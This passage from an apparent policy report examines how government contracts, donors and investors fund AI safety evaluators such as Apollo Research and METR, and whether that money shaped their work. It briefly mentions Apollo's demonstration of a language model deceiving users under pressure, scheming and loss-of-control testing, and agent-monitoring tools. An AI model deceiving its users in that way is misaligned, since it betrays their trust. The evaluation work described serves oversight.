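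| Apollo Research | Probably £155,012 (2024) | $1,535,480 (2023); $2,178,700 (date unknown) | Contracts, amounts unknown (2024) | Seed round, amount unknown (2026) |
| Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs | £1,212,026 (2024) | | | $80 million (2025) |
| Gray Swan | £440,000 (date unknown) | | Red teaming, amounts unknown | |
| FAR.AI | Share of €1.8 million (announced 2026) | Over $30 million (date unknown) | | |
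| SecureBio | $331,800 (2025); share of €1.8 million (announced 2026) | | Projects and licences, amounts unknown (2025) | |

Irregular's three DSIT contracts total about $1.6 million (at $1.30 to the pound), or 2% of what its investors put in. FAR.AI shares the Commission's CBRN contract with five other organisations, and the whole contract is worth less than 7% of the donations FAR.AI has received.

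Investors expect a share of future profits, so the $80 million Irregular raised from them shows that they expected it to find customers, not that it already had them. DSIT, by contrast, was a customer paying for work it wanted done. Its payments also came more than a year earlier, when the company may have had little other income.

For Gray Swan and SecureBio, the only payments with known amounts come from governments, perhaps because governments publish their contracts and AI companies generally don't. Both evaluators have also worked for AI companies, and that work could bring in more than their government contracts. The same bias affects the other rows, so the government's share of income is probably smaller than the public figures suggest.

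Evaluators' income from AI developers is the hardest to establish, because a developer may name outside testers it did not pay. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as independent labs that had helped it check for key risks, and cited its report on the o3 model. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of autonomy, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and hacking, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, but these were not necessarily five separate sales. The survey asked about tests that the developer had "commissioned", and OpenAI's answer included METR, which takes no money from AI companies.

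### METR's donors and free tokens

METR says it is funded by donations, and its list of supporters includes foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK institute. Its first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced the grant in October 2024, alongside parallel work at RAND. According to summaries of the announcement, METR's share was about $17 million. If so, METR alone received about £13 million from donors, nearly as much as DSIT committed in its twelve contracts from July 2024 to July 2025.

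METR planned to use part of the money to help companies, governments and other partners run its tests. Donors may therefore have paid for help that governments would otherwise have had to buy. This would make the government contracts look small even if governments were using a lot of METR's work.

METR has become stricter about money from people at AI companies. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, but not from senior decision-makers, and only if such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* says it can no longer accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

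METR's refusal of cash from developers reduces its dependence on them but does not end it, because METR still accepts free access to their models for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Barnes gave this as an example of a conflicting incentive. A developer that disliked a report could end that free access, and METR would then have to pay for it or do less research.

The AI Office contract is too small to replace either source of support. In November 2026, METR's website listed 27 technical and six operations staff, besides its leaders and policy team. At $250,000 each, the figure used earlier for the US institute, those 33 people would cost about $8.3 million a year. The Commission's budget for the loss-of-control lot, which METR probably works on, is €600,000 a year, or about $680,000. Even if METR were the lot's only supplier, that money would cover about one month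 of those staff costs each year.

### How long one contract would have paid for Apollo

By the time Apollo Research was a year old, it had a paid contract with the UK institute to develop evaluations for deception, according to its May 2024 update (Apollo Research, 2024). This was probably DSIT's £155,012 contract with Rethink Priorities, Apollo's fiscal sponsor, although neither DSIT's notice nor Apollo's update connects the two.

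Apollo had grown from the equivalent of seven full-time staff to 15 in about eight months. It did not give its total costs, but the £10,000 a month per specialist used earlier gives a rough figure:

- Monthly cost: 15 × £10,000 = £150,000
- Yearly cost: 12 × £150,000 = £1.8 million
- Share covered by the contract: £155,012 ÷ £1.8 million = about 9%
- Time covered: £155,012 ÷ £150,000 = about one month

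The one-month estimate leaves out computing and office costs, which would have used up the money sooner. But Apollo called its own pay uncompetitive, so salaries may have been lower than assumed and the money may have lasted longer. If each person cost only £7,000 a month, the contract would have lasted about six weeks.

The money from Apollo's contract could have paid three people for five months, long enough to build a set of tests. It was therefore a reasonable price for a single project, but it could not have supported the organisation.

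By May 2024 Apollo had received money from seven philanthropic sources and had two commercial contracts. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records a second grant of $2,178,700, on top of the $1.5 million for start-up costs. The two grants add up to about £2.9 million, enough to pay 15 people for 19 months.

Apollo Research reported in December 2024 that its reserves had covered an average of nine months' costs in the second half of that year. It had hired five more people by then, so nine months' costs for a staff of 20 would have been about £1.8 million, more than eleven times the probable value of the UK contract.

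Only a much larger contract would change this result. The £5 million that DSIT agreed to pay Rethink Priorities UK in July 2025 would cover a staff of 20 for about two years, but a different team probably did the contracted work.

### Why Apollo became a company

In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a type of US company that can make profits for investors but also commits to a public purpose. However, in late 2024 it had obtained US non-profit status for a foundation of its own and expected to leave its sponsor within months.

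Apollo Research said it made the change partly because it expected demand for its research and evaluations to keep rising and thought a non-profit would struggle to meet that demand. It also argued that safety research and tools were far behind what was needed, and that a company could grow faster. It expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

As part of the plan, Apollo set up a separate team to sell tools for monitoring AI agents, starting with coding agents. To pay for this, it raised a seed round (a young company's first large investment) led by the investment firm 50Y. Apollo did not publish how much it raised, but investors offered more than it wanted to take. Donors would continue to pay for some of its policy work and research.

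By Apollo's account, private demand led to the largest change in how it was financed. Apollo did not list government customers among its reasons, and it wanted to sell its product first to companies that develop or use the most advanced AI agents. Some of the demand for its evaluations may have come from the EU's Code of Practice, but Apollo did not mention the Code.

The new arrangement is some way from the one Apollo's founders hoped for in 2023, which relied entirely on philanthropic or public money. An evaluator that also sells monitoring software to developers might lose a sale by publishing a harsh report. To protect its mission, Apollo reserved two board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and who may put that mission before other considerations. Only one of those seats existed at the start, on a board of three. It went to the AI forecaster Daniel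 Kokotajlo, who was not a complete outsider because he was already an Apollo adviser by April 2024.

Apollo's new investor-backed company also paid the non-profit for the intellectual property its donors had funded, at a price based on an outside firm's valuation. The non-profit can spend the money on related work, such as research on evaluations.

### Who pays evaluators to work inside a developer?

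In November 2026 OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the first four as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. No government is known to have bought any of this work, and donors seem to be paying for much of it.

Transluce's staff are taking no payment from OpenAI for their six-week pilot, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace, but Transluce has to fund their salaries. METR's policy also rules out payment. Goodfire may have a more ordinary commercial arrangement, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's arrangement looked much like contract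 work.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's part is a large commitment for a small organisation, and it is unclear who pays for it. If each person cost £10,000 a month, the team would cost £240,000, about one and a half times the probable value of Apollo's 2024 contract with the UK institute. At American salaries, it could cost twice as much.

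OpenAI presented the pilots as a way to keep its commitments under the White House accord, according to thezvi. If the accord did prompt the pilots, the government created work that not all evaluators were paid to do. Transluce got access to unreleased models, which it could not have bought, but its donors have to pay for the time its staff spend using those models.

AVERI, Miles Brundage's auditing institute, took no compensation for auditing Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from six companies, including Google DeepMind.

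Unpaid evaluators avoid one obvious conflict of interest, but unpaid work would be expensive to continue on a large scale. A permanent team of six would cost about £720,000 a year, so teams at ten developers would cost about £7.2 million, half of what DSIT committed in its year of competitions. Donors might pay that for a while. Brundage has suggested that the industry could instead pay into a common pool. A developer could then not punish a critical evaluator by withholding its fee, although somebody would still have to choose which evaluators got the money. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

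### A few hundred people

Dedicated outside evaluation probably employs only a few hundred people worldwide, even with the government institutes included. The known numbers of staff give a rough idea:

| Organisation | People |
|---|---|
| UK institute | Over 100 technical staff |
| AI Office's safety unit | A little over 40 |
| Apollo Research | 36 |
| METR | At least 33 |
| US institute | At most about 40, judging by its budget |

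The counts in the table add up to about 250 people. The count for Apollo Research comes from its 2026 staff list and excludes board members and advisers. Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, SecureBio and Transluce are missing from the table, and if they employed 20 people each on evaluations, the total would be about 350. Counting consultants at firms like Deloitte, who also do other work, would raise it further, and counting the developers' own testers would raise it much more. However, some of the people in the table write policy, supervise developers or build software. The numbers are also recent, and Apollo had fewer than half as many staff in May 2024.

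Government purchases look larger relative to the small size of the field. At £120,000 a year per person, DSIT's £14.3 million in contracts from July 2024 to July 2025 could have employed about 120 people for a year, perhaps a third of the field. But consultancies and established organisations won most of that money. The £1.36 million that DSIT is known to have awarded to Gray Swan and Pattern Labs in that period could have employed about 11 people for a year.

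Young evaluation organizations also compete with AI companies for staff. Apollo lost some candidates to industry because it could not match their salary expectations or make firm offers quickly enough. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's recruitment to some degree, especially because pay at AI companies was rising fast. Short government contracts do little to solve this problem.

### Does a government contract bring other customers?

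A government contract may be worth more than its price to a new evaluator if it helps the company earn other people's trust. A company that the British government has chosen to test AI models can approach developers and investors more easily than one without that record. Its staff learn what officials consider good evidence, and may meet developers through the institute. Government work can also lead to security clearance, which usually requires sponsorship by a public body or a cleared contractor.

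Even a small effect could matter. Irregular raised $80 million in 2025. If its DSIT contracts made that investment two percentage points more likely, they added $1.6 million in expected investment, about as much as DSIT paid. This slightly overstates the contracts' value, because the founders gave investors part of the company in return.

Irregular is also the best example in favour of the argument. DSIT hired it in February 2024, when it was called Pattern Labs and was still avoiding publicity. In 2025 OpenAI named it alongside METR and Apollo as an outside tester, and investors backed it that September. This sequence fits the argument, but no statement from OpenAI or the investors credits the government work. The founders' abilities might have impressed OpenAI even without the DSIT contract.

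Apollo gained at least as much from the government's attention as from its money. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, it demonstrated that a language model could deceive its users under pressure. The BBC and Bloomberg covered the demonstration, and the head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission referred to it in a speech. About a year later, Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 before release, expanded its work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and began partnerships with Amazon and Microsoft. The summit probably helped build its reputation. No contract for the demonstration has turned up, so an evaluator may be able to gain credibility from government work without being paid for it.

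Apollo's leaders still spent much of their time on fundraising in December 2024, after a year and a half that included the summit, a UK government contract and the test of o1. They were looking for donors who would promise millions every year. Apollo might have struggled even more without the government work, but the contract had clearly not made other funders easy to find.

METR worked with developers before it worked with government, and Gray Swan says it did too. That earlier work may have given both organizations the credential that impressed the government.

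SecureBio's relationship with the US institute can't have helped it much in winning its European contract. Bids for the European work closed on 25 August 2025, and the institute didn't place its first paid order with SecureBio until 17 October, a few months before SecureBio announced the European contract. SecureBio had signed a general agreement with the institute 11 days before the bid deadline. It could have mentioned that agreement in its bid, but it had no completed work for the institute to show.

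The argument is stronger for repeat sales to governments. Suppliers that had received direct awards from DSIT won almost half of the money in its later competitions, and NIST would consider only companies with previous experience for its cyber tasks. An early contract helps a company meet such a requirement, although work for an AI company might do equally well. Part of the DSIT suppliers' advantage may also have come from knowing what DSIT wanted, which would not help much with a different customer.

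The claim about security clearance has less support. We found no public example of an evaluator that gained clearance through one of these contracts, but a company doing secret work might not advertise it. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) gave the US government's growing interest in Apollo as the reason for opening a Washington office, which would work on AI risks in government procurement and national security, among other things. We found no US government contract with Apollo, so for now the office is a cost to the company.

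A better test could compare firms that narrowly lost DSIT's competitions with those that narrowly won, which DSIT could do because it scored the bids. If the winners later found more private customers than the losers, the contract itself probably helped. If both groups did equally well, DSIT had merely picked companies that other buyers would have chosen too.

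## Did government purchases change what evaluators work on?

Government purchases changed what established firms work on more than what specialist evaluators work on. Hack The Box, a cyber-training company, and SpecterOps, a security firm, built simulated networks for the UK institute and now sell similar networks for testing AI models. METR and Apollo Research continued to work on their own subjects, although both adopted the institute's free testing software.

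A government can influence what an evaluator works on even if it did not help create the evaluator. METR, for example, would exist without the AI Office but might choose its next project because the office will pay for it. The best sign of this influence is an evaluator starting to make something new and making it to the buyer's specifications.

### What DSIT asked cyber suppliers to build

DSIT bought two sets of simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. Hack The Box built the one that represents critical national infrastructure. DSIT's notice lists the supplier of the other, which represents a company's network, as "SpecOpsInc". This is almost certainly SpecterOps, since SpecterOps (2026) gives the company's legal name as Specter Ops, Inc. and quotes the institute thanking it for designing and building the institute's ranges. The notice for the infrastructure range on Contracts Finder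 (2025) shows that DSIT set nearly the same requirements for both.

In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025), a researcher at the institute (AISI), explained why it wanted ranges. It had started with capture-the-flag challenges, which are easy to grade because software only has to check whether the model found the hidden text. But these challenges usually involve a few Linux machines that can all reach each other, with nobody watching for intruders. An attacker in a real company has to deal with Windows computers, firewalls, dead ends and security staff.

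To make a network realistic, the supplier has to run several operating systems, separate parts of the network with firewalls and install working monitoring tools. It also has to scatter clues, such as a document on one machine that describes how another part of the network is built, which the model has to remember and return to later. Software can generate ranges automatically from stock parts, but Ghanem said this makes it hard to create a coherent story, so people have to design the network as a whole. The designers could leave out the first break-in because the institute's ranges assumed that the attacker was already inside.

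DSIT's other requirements were harder to meet on a range than on a simple challenge:

- **A solver for each task.** The supplier has to write a complete attack that works. On a large network this can take many steps, and a later change to one machine may break it.
- **An automated grader.** Finding a hidden text gives only a pass or a fail. The institute also wanted to know how far a model got, which a supplier can measure with checkpoints along the way. For infrastructure, the grader may have to detect whether the model changed how a simulated industrial controller behaves.
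- **Human baselines.** Hundreds of players may have tried a public challenge, so their times are available for free. Nobody has tried a new private one, so somebody has to pay experts to attempt it.

Secrecy adds to these costs. Players publish solutions to public challenges, and a model may have seen them in training. DSIT banned models with logging for both ranges, so a supplier can't easily check the difficulty of its tasks on a commercial model, whose developer may keep a record. The supplier would have to run a model on its own computers or leave the trial runs to the institute and risk delivering a task that is too easy. DSIT also asked Gray Swan for "non-public" challenges, according to Contracts Finder (2024).

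A consultancy may not mind keeping its tests private, but a research non-profit gives up more by doing so, because it attracts donors and staff partly by publishing its work.

DSIT enforced the requirements through payment. Under its order form with Hack The Box, DSIT agreed to pay after the preparation phase and after each successfully completed scenario. A supplier that built something different, even if it was more interesting, might not have been paid. Hack The Box started on 2 January 2025 and originally had until 31 March, although the published notice gives the end date as 30 June.

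Other specifications left suppliers more freedom. In *Accessible Cyber Attacks Evaluations and Research*, DSIT asked the supplier to plan a full suite of tests for dangerous capabilities and explain why it was comprehensive. The supplier would also advise on DSIT's other evaluations, so it could influence what DSIT bought next. By contrast, DSIT promised detailed guidance on each deliverable for its chemistry and biology tests. The largest contract, with Rethink Priorities UK, has one of the vaguest public descriptions. DSIT asked for "high quality research and evaluations" to support decision-makers, though the tender documents presumably gave more detail.

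### Why the institute could not buy a range off the shelf

The institute looked at existing ranges before commissioning its own and found none suitable. Ghanem said most were for training people. These tend to teach one weakness at a time and contain few false leads, while a real attack involves a lot of fruitless exploration. Other ranges suited AI systems of the early 2020s, which worked very differently from language models.

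He also suggested that nobody had built better ranges because the people with the right skills were busy defending real networks, which he thought was probably a good thing. If he was right, DSIT's money drew some of them away from other security work for a few months. The lack of realistic ranges was a research gap in the sense used here, but firms filled it only once a customer paid them to.

### How Inspect spread beyond the contracts

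DSIT also required both ranges to work with Inspect, the institute's testing software. Inspect runs a model through a test, scores the result and keeps a log of each step. When every supplier uses it, the institute can run tests from different suppliers in the same way and compare the models' results.

This requirement gave suppliers less freedom in how they built the ranges. By default, Inspect mostly supported simple networks of containers, which are software packages that share one operating system. The institute wanted separate virtual machines instead, and Ghanem said it was still exploring the tools to run them. Suppliers therefore probably had to build for a system that was still changing.

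The institute released Inspect for free in May 2024, and evaluators adopted it without a contract requiring them to. Apollo Research announced in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that it was replacing its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial. It had worried about losing control over design decisions and spending weeks moving its existing tests, but decided the switch was worth it because Inspect would gain features that Apollo would need months to build itself. Sharing tests with partners had also been "quite painful" when each used different software.

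METR also chose Inspect. On the web page for Vivaria, its own testing tool, METR now recommends that new projects consider Inspect instead. In a June 2026 announcement by AISI, a METR engineer called Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations.

These moves changed the evaluators' tools but apparently not their research questions. Apollo still tested for deception after switching to Inspect. Using Inspect presumably makes it easier for an evaluator to take on work for the institute, but Apollo did not give that as a reason for switching. Apollo also influenced Inspect, whose team sometimes added a feature the morning after Apollo asked for it.

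Such software can considerably shape a smaller organisation's work. Since January 2025, for example, the institute has paid Arcadia Impact, a non-profit, to maintain Inspect Evals, a free collection of tests that run on Inspect. According to Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, Arcadia had delivered work worth about £110,000 by September 2025. It then asked for enough money to double its staff to three full-time, but budget constraints and a new requirement to include VAT instead reduced its capacity to the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff.

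The institute steered Arcadia into maintaining software, which researchers seldom get credit for, and donors then had to pay part of the cost. Arcadia asked them for $50,000 to cover the next three months and got it. Marius Hobbhahn, who gave $10,000, runs Apollo, which depends on Inspect. He said a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

### Grants for neglected research

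The institute's Challenge Fund comes closest to allowing a direct comparison between public money spent to meet demand and public money spent to fill research gaps. It offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project to address "gaps and challenges" in the institute's priority research areas (Contracts Finder, 2025). DSIT's contract with Rethink Priorities UK was worth as much as 25 of the largest grants.

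| | Cyber range contracts | Challenge Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the work | DSIT | The applicant |
| Who can apply | Approved suppliers, including companies | Researchers at universities, research bodies and non-profits |
| What the money buys | A finished range that meets the specification | Research that would not otherwise happen |
| When payment arrives | For Hack The Box, after each completed stage | At first after the project, later every month |

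DSIT (2025) promised to give priority to ideas that "would not be realised without this support", which is an unusual and useful rule. DSIT's cyber contracts had no such condition, because a buyer that needs a test does not care whether the supplier would have built it anyway. But applicants have a reason to say that their work depends on the grant, and the institute can rarely check whether that is true.

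The fund probably also directed researchers towards gaps that the institute already cared about. The institute chose the priority areas, and its staff helped shortlisted applicants refine their proposals. Three months after the launch, the institute revised the priorities to match its own research agenda more closely. Applicants could propose other topics, but they would have had good reason to choose one on the list.

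AISI originally planned to pay grants at the end of each project, after it had approved a final report, with part-payments only in some cases. These terms were worse for a small organisation than those of many contracts. A non-profit with a £200,000 grant might have had to spend the whole sum before receiving any of it. After feedback from potential applicants, AISI changed the terms in June 2025 to monthly payments in arrears, which it said would ease cash flow, "particularly for smaller organisations". By then it had received over a hundred applications.

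The institute also made the process much faster. Originally, applicants could wait up to 12 weeks to be shortlisted, another 12 for a decision and four more to start, plus the time to write the full application. Under the later terms in AISI's *Grants*, the whole process should take about 12 weeks at most, similar to the wait for several DSIT contracts.

DSIT said at the launch that it would announce successful projects within 12 weeks. Applications closed on 1 August 2025, but no list of awards has turned up. Without the names, it is impossible to check whether recipients took up new subjects or were paid for work they were already doing. Even with a full list, the comparison would be limited. Companies such as Pattern Labs could not apply, so differences between the two groups might reflect the type of organisation rather than the type of funding.

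The institute has published the results of an earlier programme, the Systemic Safety Grants, which supported 20 projects. Most were not closely related to testing frontier models. One, according to AISI, looked at how to stop AI from using a photo to work out where someone is.

A newer fund, The Alignment Project, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, almost twice the value of DSIT's twelve competed contracts. The UK institute, other governments, companies and donors provided the money. The fund supports research on making AI systems behave as intended, rather than on testing whether they do. A researcher who cares most about neglected questions may now find more money there than in evaluation contracts.

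### Firms that came from other work

The evidence that government purchases changed what evaluators work on is strongest for the two firms that built the cyber ranges. Both had relevant skills, but the institute wanted something different from existing training products.

SpecterOps now sells the kind of product that DSIT specified. Its *Cyber Ranges for AI* page advertises large, realistic networks with known completion paths and comparisons with human completion rates, which correspond closely to DSIT's realistic networks, solvers and baselines. The page also includes the institute's thanks, evidently to attract customers. The firm says that both governments and AI companies use such ranges, so DSIT's demand may since have become less important to it.

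Hack The Box followed a similar path, launching a range for testing AI models in December 2025, almost a year after its DSIT contract began. Its chief product officer, Gerasimos Marketos, told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the company was addressing an "urgent need to continuously validate AI systems". It aimed the product at large companies, security providers and governments. Amazon also used Hack The Box environments to test its Nova 2.0 Lite model, according to Hack The Box's *Continuous AI evaluations*.

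This sequence does not prove that DSIT's contract led to the later product. AI models were getting much better at hacking in 2025, and a company that runs hacking exercises would have noticed anyway. Marketos attributed the product to market need. Still, DSIT paid Hack The Box to learn how to build ranges for AI agents before the company launched its own, which at least made the change cheaper.

The biosecurity organisations are weaker evidence that government purchases changed evaluators' work, because SecureBio and Signature Science both named private customers as well as government ones. Rethink Priorities changed its work the most, going from general research to DSIT's hacking challenges. But there is no known statement of its reasons, and another group may have done much of the work on the challenges.

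Specialist evaluators seem to have changed less. Four of DSIT's twelve competed contracts, worth £2.6 million, were purely for hacking tests, and none was specifically for tests of deception. Apollo still stayed with deception instead of moving into hacking to win such contracts. METR's contract with the AI Office is about loss of control, which METR was already studying before the office existed. Their donors probably made this possible, since a company that depended on DSIT would have found it harder to ignore what DSIT wanted to buy.

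### Did the UK institute leave less room for others?

The UK institute may also have held back outside evaluators by hiring people who could have worked for them or founded new ones. The Frontier AI Taskforce announced in its first progress report that it had hired people with experience at Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, and it named both organisations as partners. The new staff may not have come straight from those jobs, but the field was tiny, and the Taskforce called them "some of the hardest people to hire in the world".

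By May 2024 the institute had over 30 technical researchers and was "one of the largest safety evaluation teams globally", according to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Apollo had the equivalent of 15 full-time staff that month. If even three of the institute's researchers would otherwise have started an evaluator together, the loss would have been significant for such a small field. The size of this effect is unknown because nobody can know which organisations the researchers would have founded.

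People also leave the institute for outside organisations. Arcadia hired Jay Bailey, who had spent about a year and a half as a research engineer at the institute, to lead the technical work on Inspect Evals. A former government tester knows what the institute needs and can tell their new team. One example is not much evidence, but such moves should become more common as more people finish a few years in government.

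Free government tools could reduce the market as well. Inspect Evals had over 200 tests by June 2026, so a company would struggle to sell a standard benchmark of coding or general knowledge. It would also struggle to sell testing software. An outside evaluator has to offer something that customers can't download, such as private tests, realistic ranges or expert staff. By giving these tools away, the institute also steers evaluators towards more difficult work.

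The institute answers that free tools help outsiders get started. Its director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that one organisation could not solve AI security alone and that the tools "lower the barrier to high-quality evaluation". When the institute released Inspect, Ian Hogarth had similarly said that start-ups, academia and civil society all had a role, and that shared software could help them coordinate.

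In June 2026 the institute published an engineering guide to the rest of its testing system, including how to isolate dangerous tests and manage access to models. The institute wrote that teams usually have to build this infrastructure from scratch. A new evaluator that can copy it needs fewer engineers to run its first serious test.

The reply is convincing on tools. Apollo and METR both judged that using Inspect was better than maintaining their own software, and they had no obvious reason to give up years of work just to please the institute. The reply is less convincing on staff, because better software does not replace an experienced researcher. But the institute's purchases grew more than fivefold as its team expanded, so its own researchers evidently did not replace outside suppliers, and may have made it a more capable buyer.

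### Why gaps and demand are hard to separate

AI safety researchers helped decide what the UK government would buy. The Taskforce's first advisory board included Paul Christiano, co-founder of the Alignment Research Center, which was then still the parent of the Taskforce's partner ARC Evals. David Krueger, who led a research group on AI alignment at Cambridge, helped plan the Taskforce's research programme. DSIT's conflict-of-interest rules applied to all of them, but under those rules advisers could still bring their field's view of which questions matter.

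The institute later funded Epoch AI to interview researchers about how to evaluate the automation of AI research, according to AISI. If the institute then bought a test that one of them had suggested, government demand would reflect what a researcher outside government had thought was missing.

Research that began outside government was probably also part of why the institute funded a bounty for tests of whether a model can copy itself. The Taskforce had mentioned ARC Evals' work on that question when it chose the group as a partner. The institute published its own test, RepliBench, in April 2025.

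The advisory board also had three members with national security roles, including the director of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. This may be why so much of DSIT's money went to hacking tests, although many AI safety researchers worry about hacking too. The two groups' priorities differ more on deception, which safety researchers had stressed from the start, but DSIT bought few tests that named it. Over several years, the number of outside evaluators working on each subject might show which group had more influence. That comparison would not work if donors made up for what the government left out, as they have so far for Apollo.
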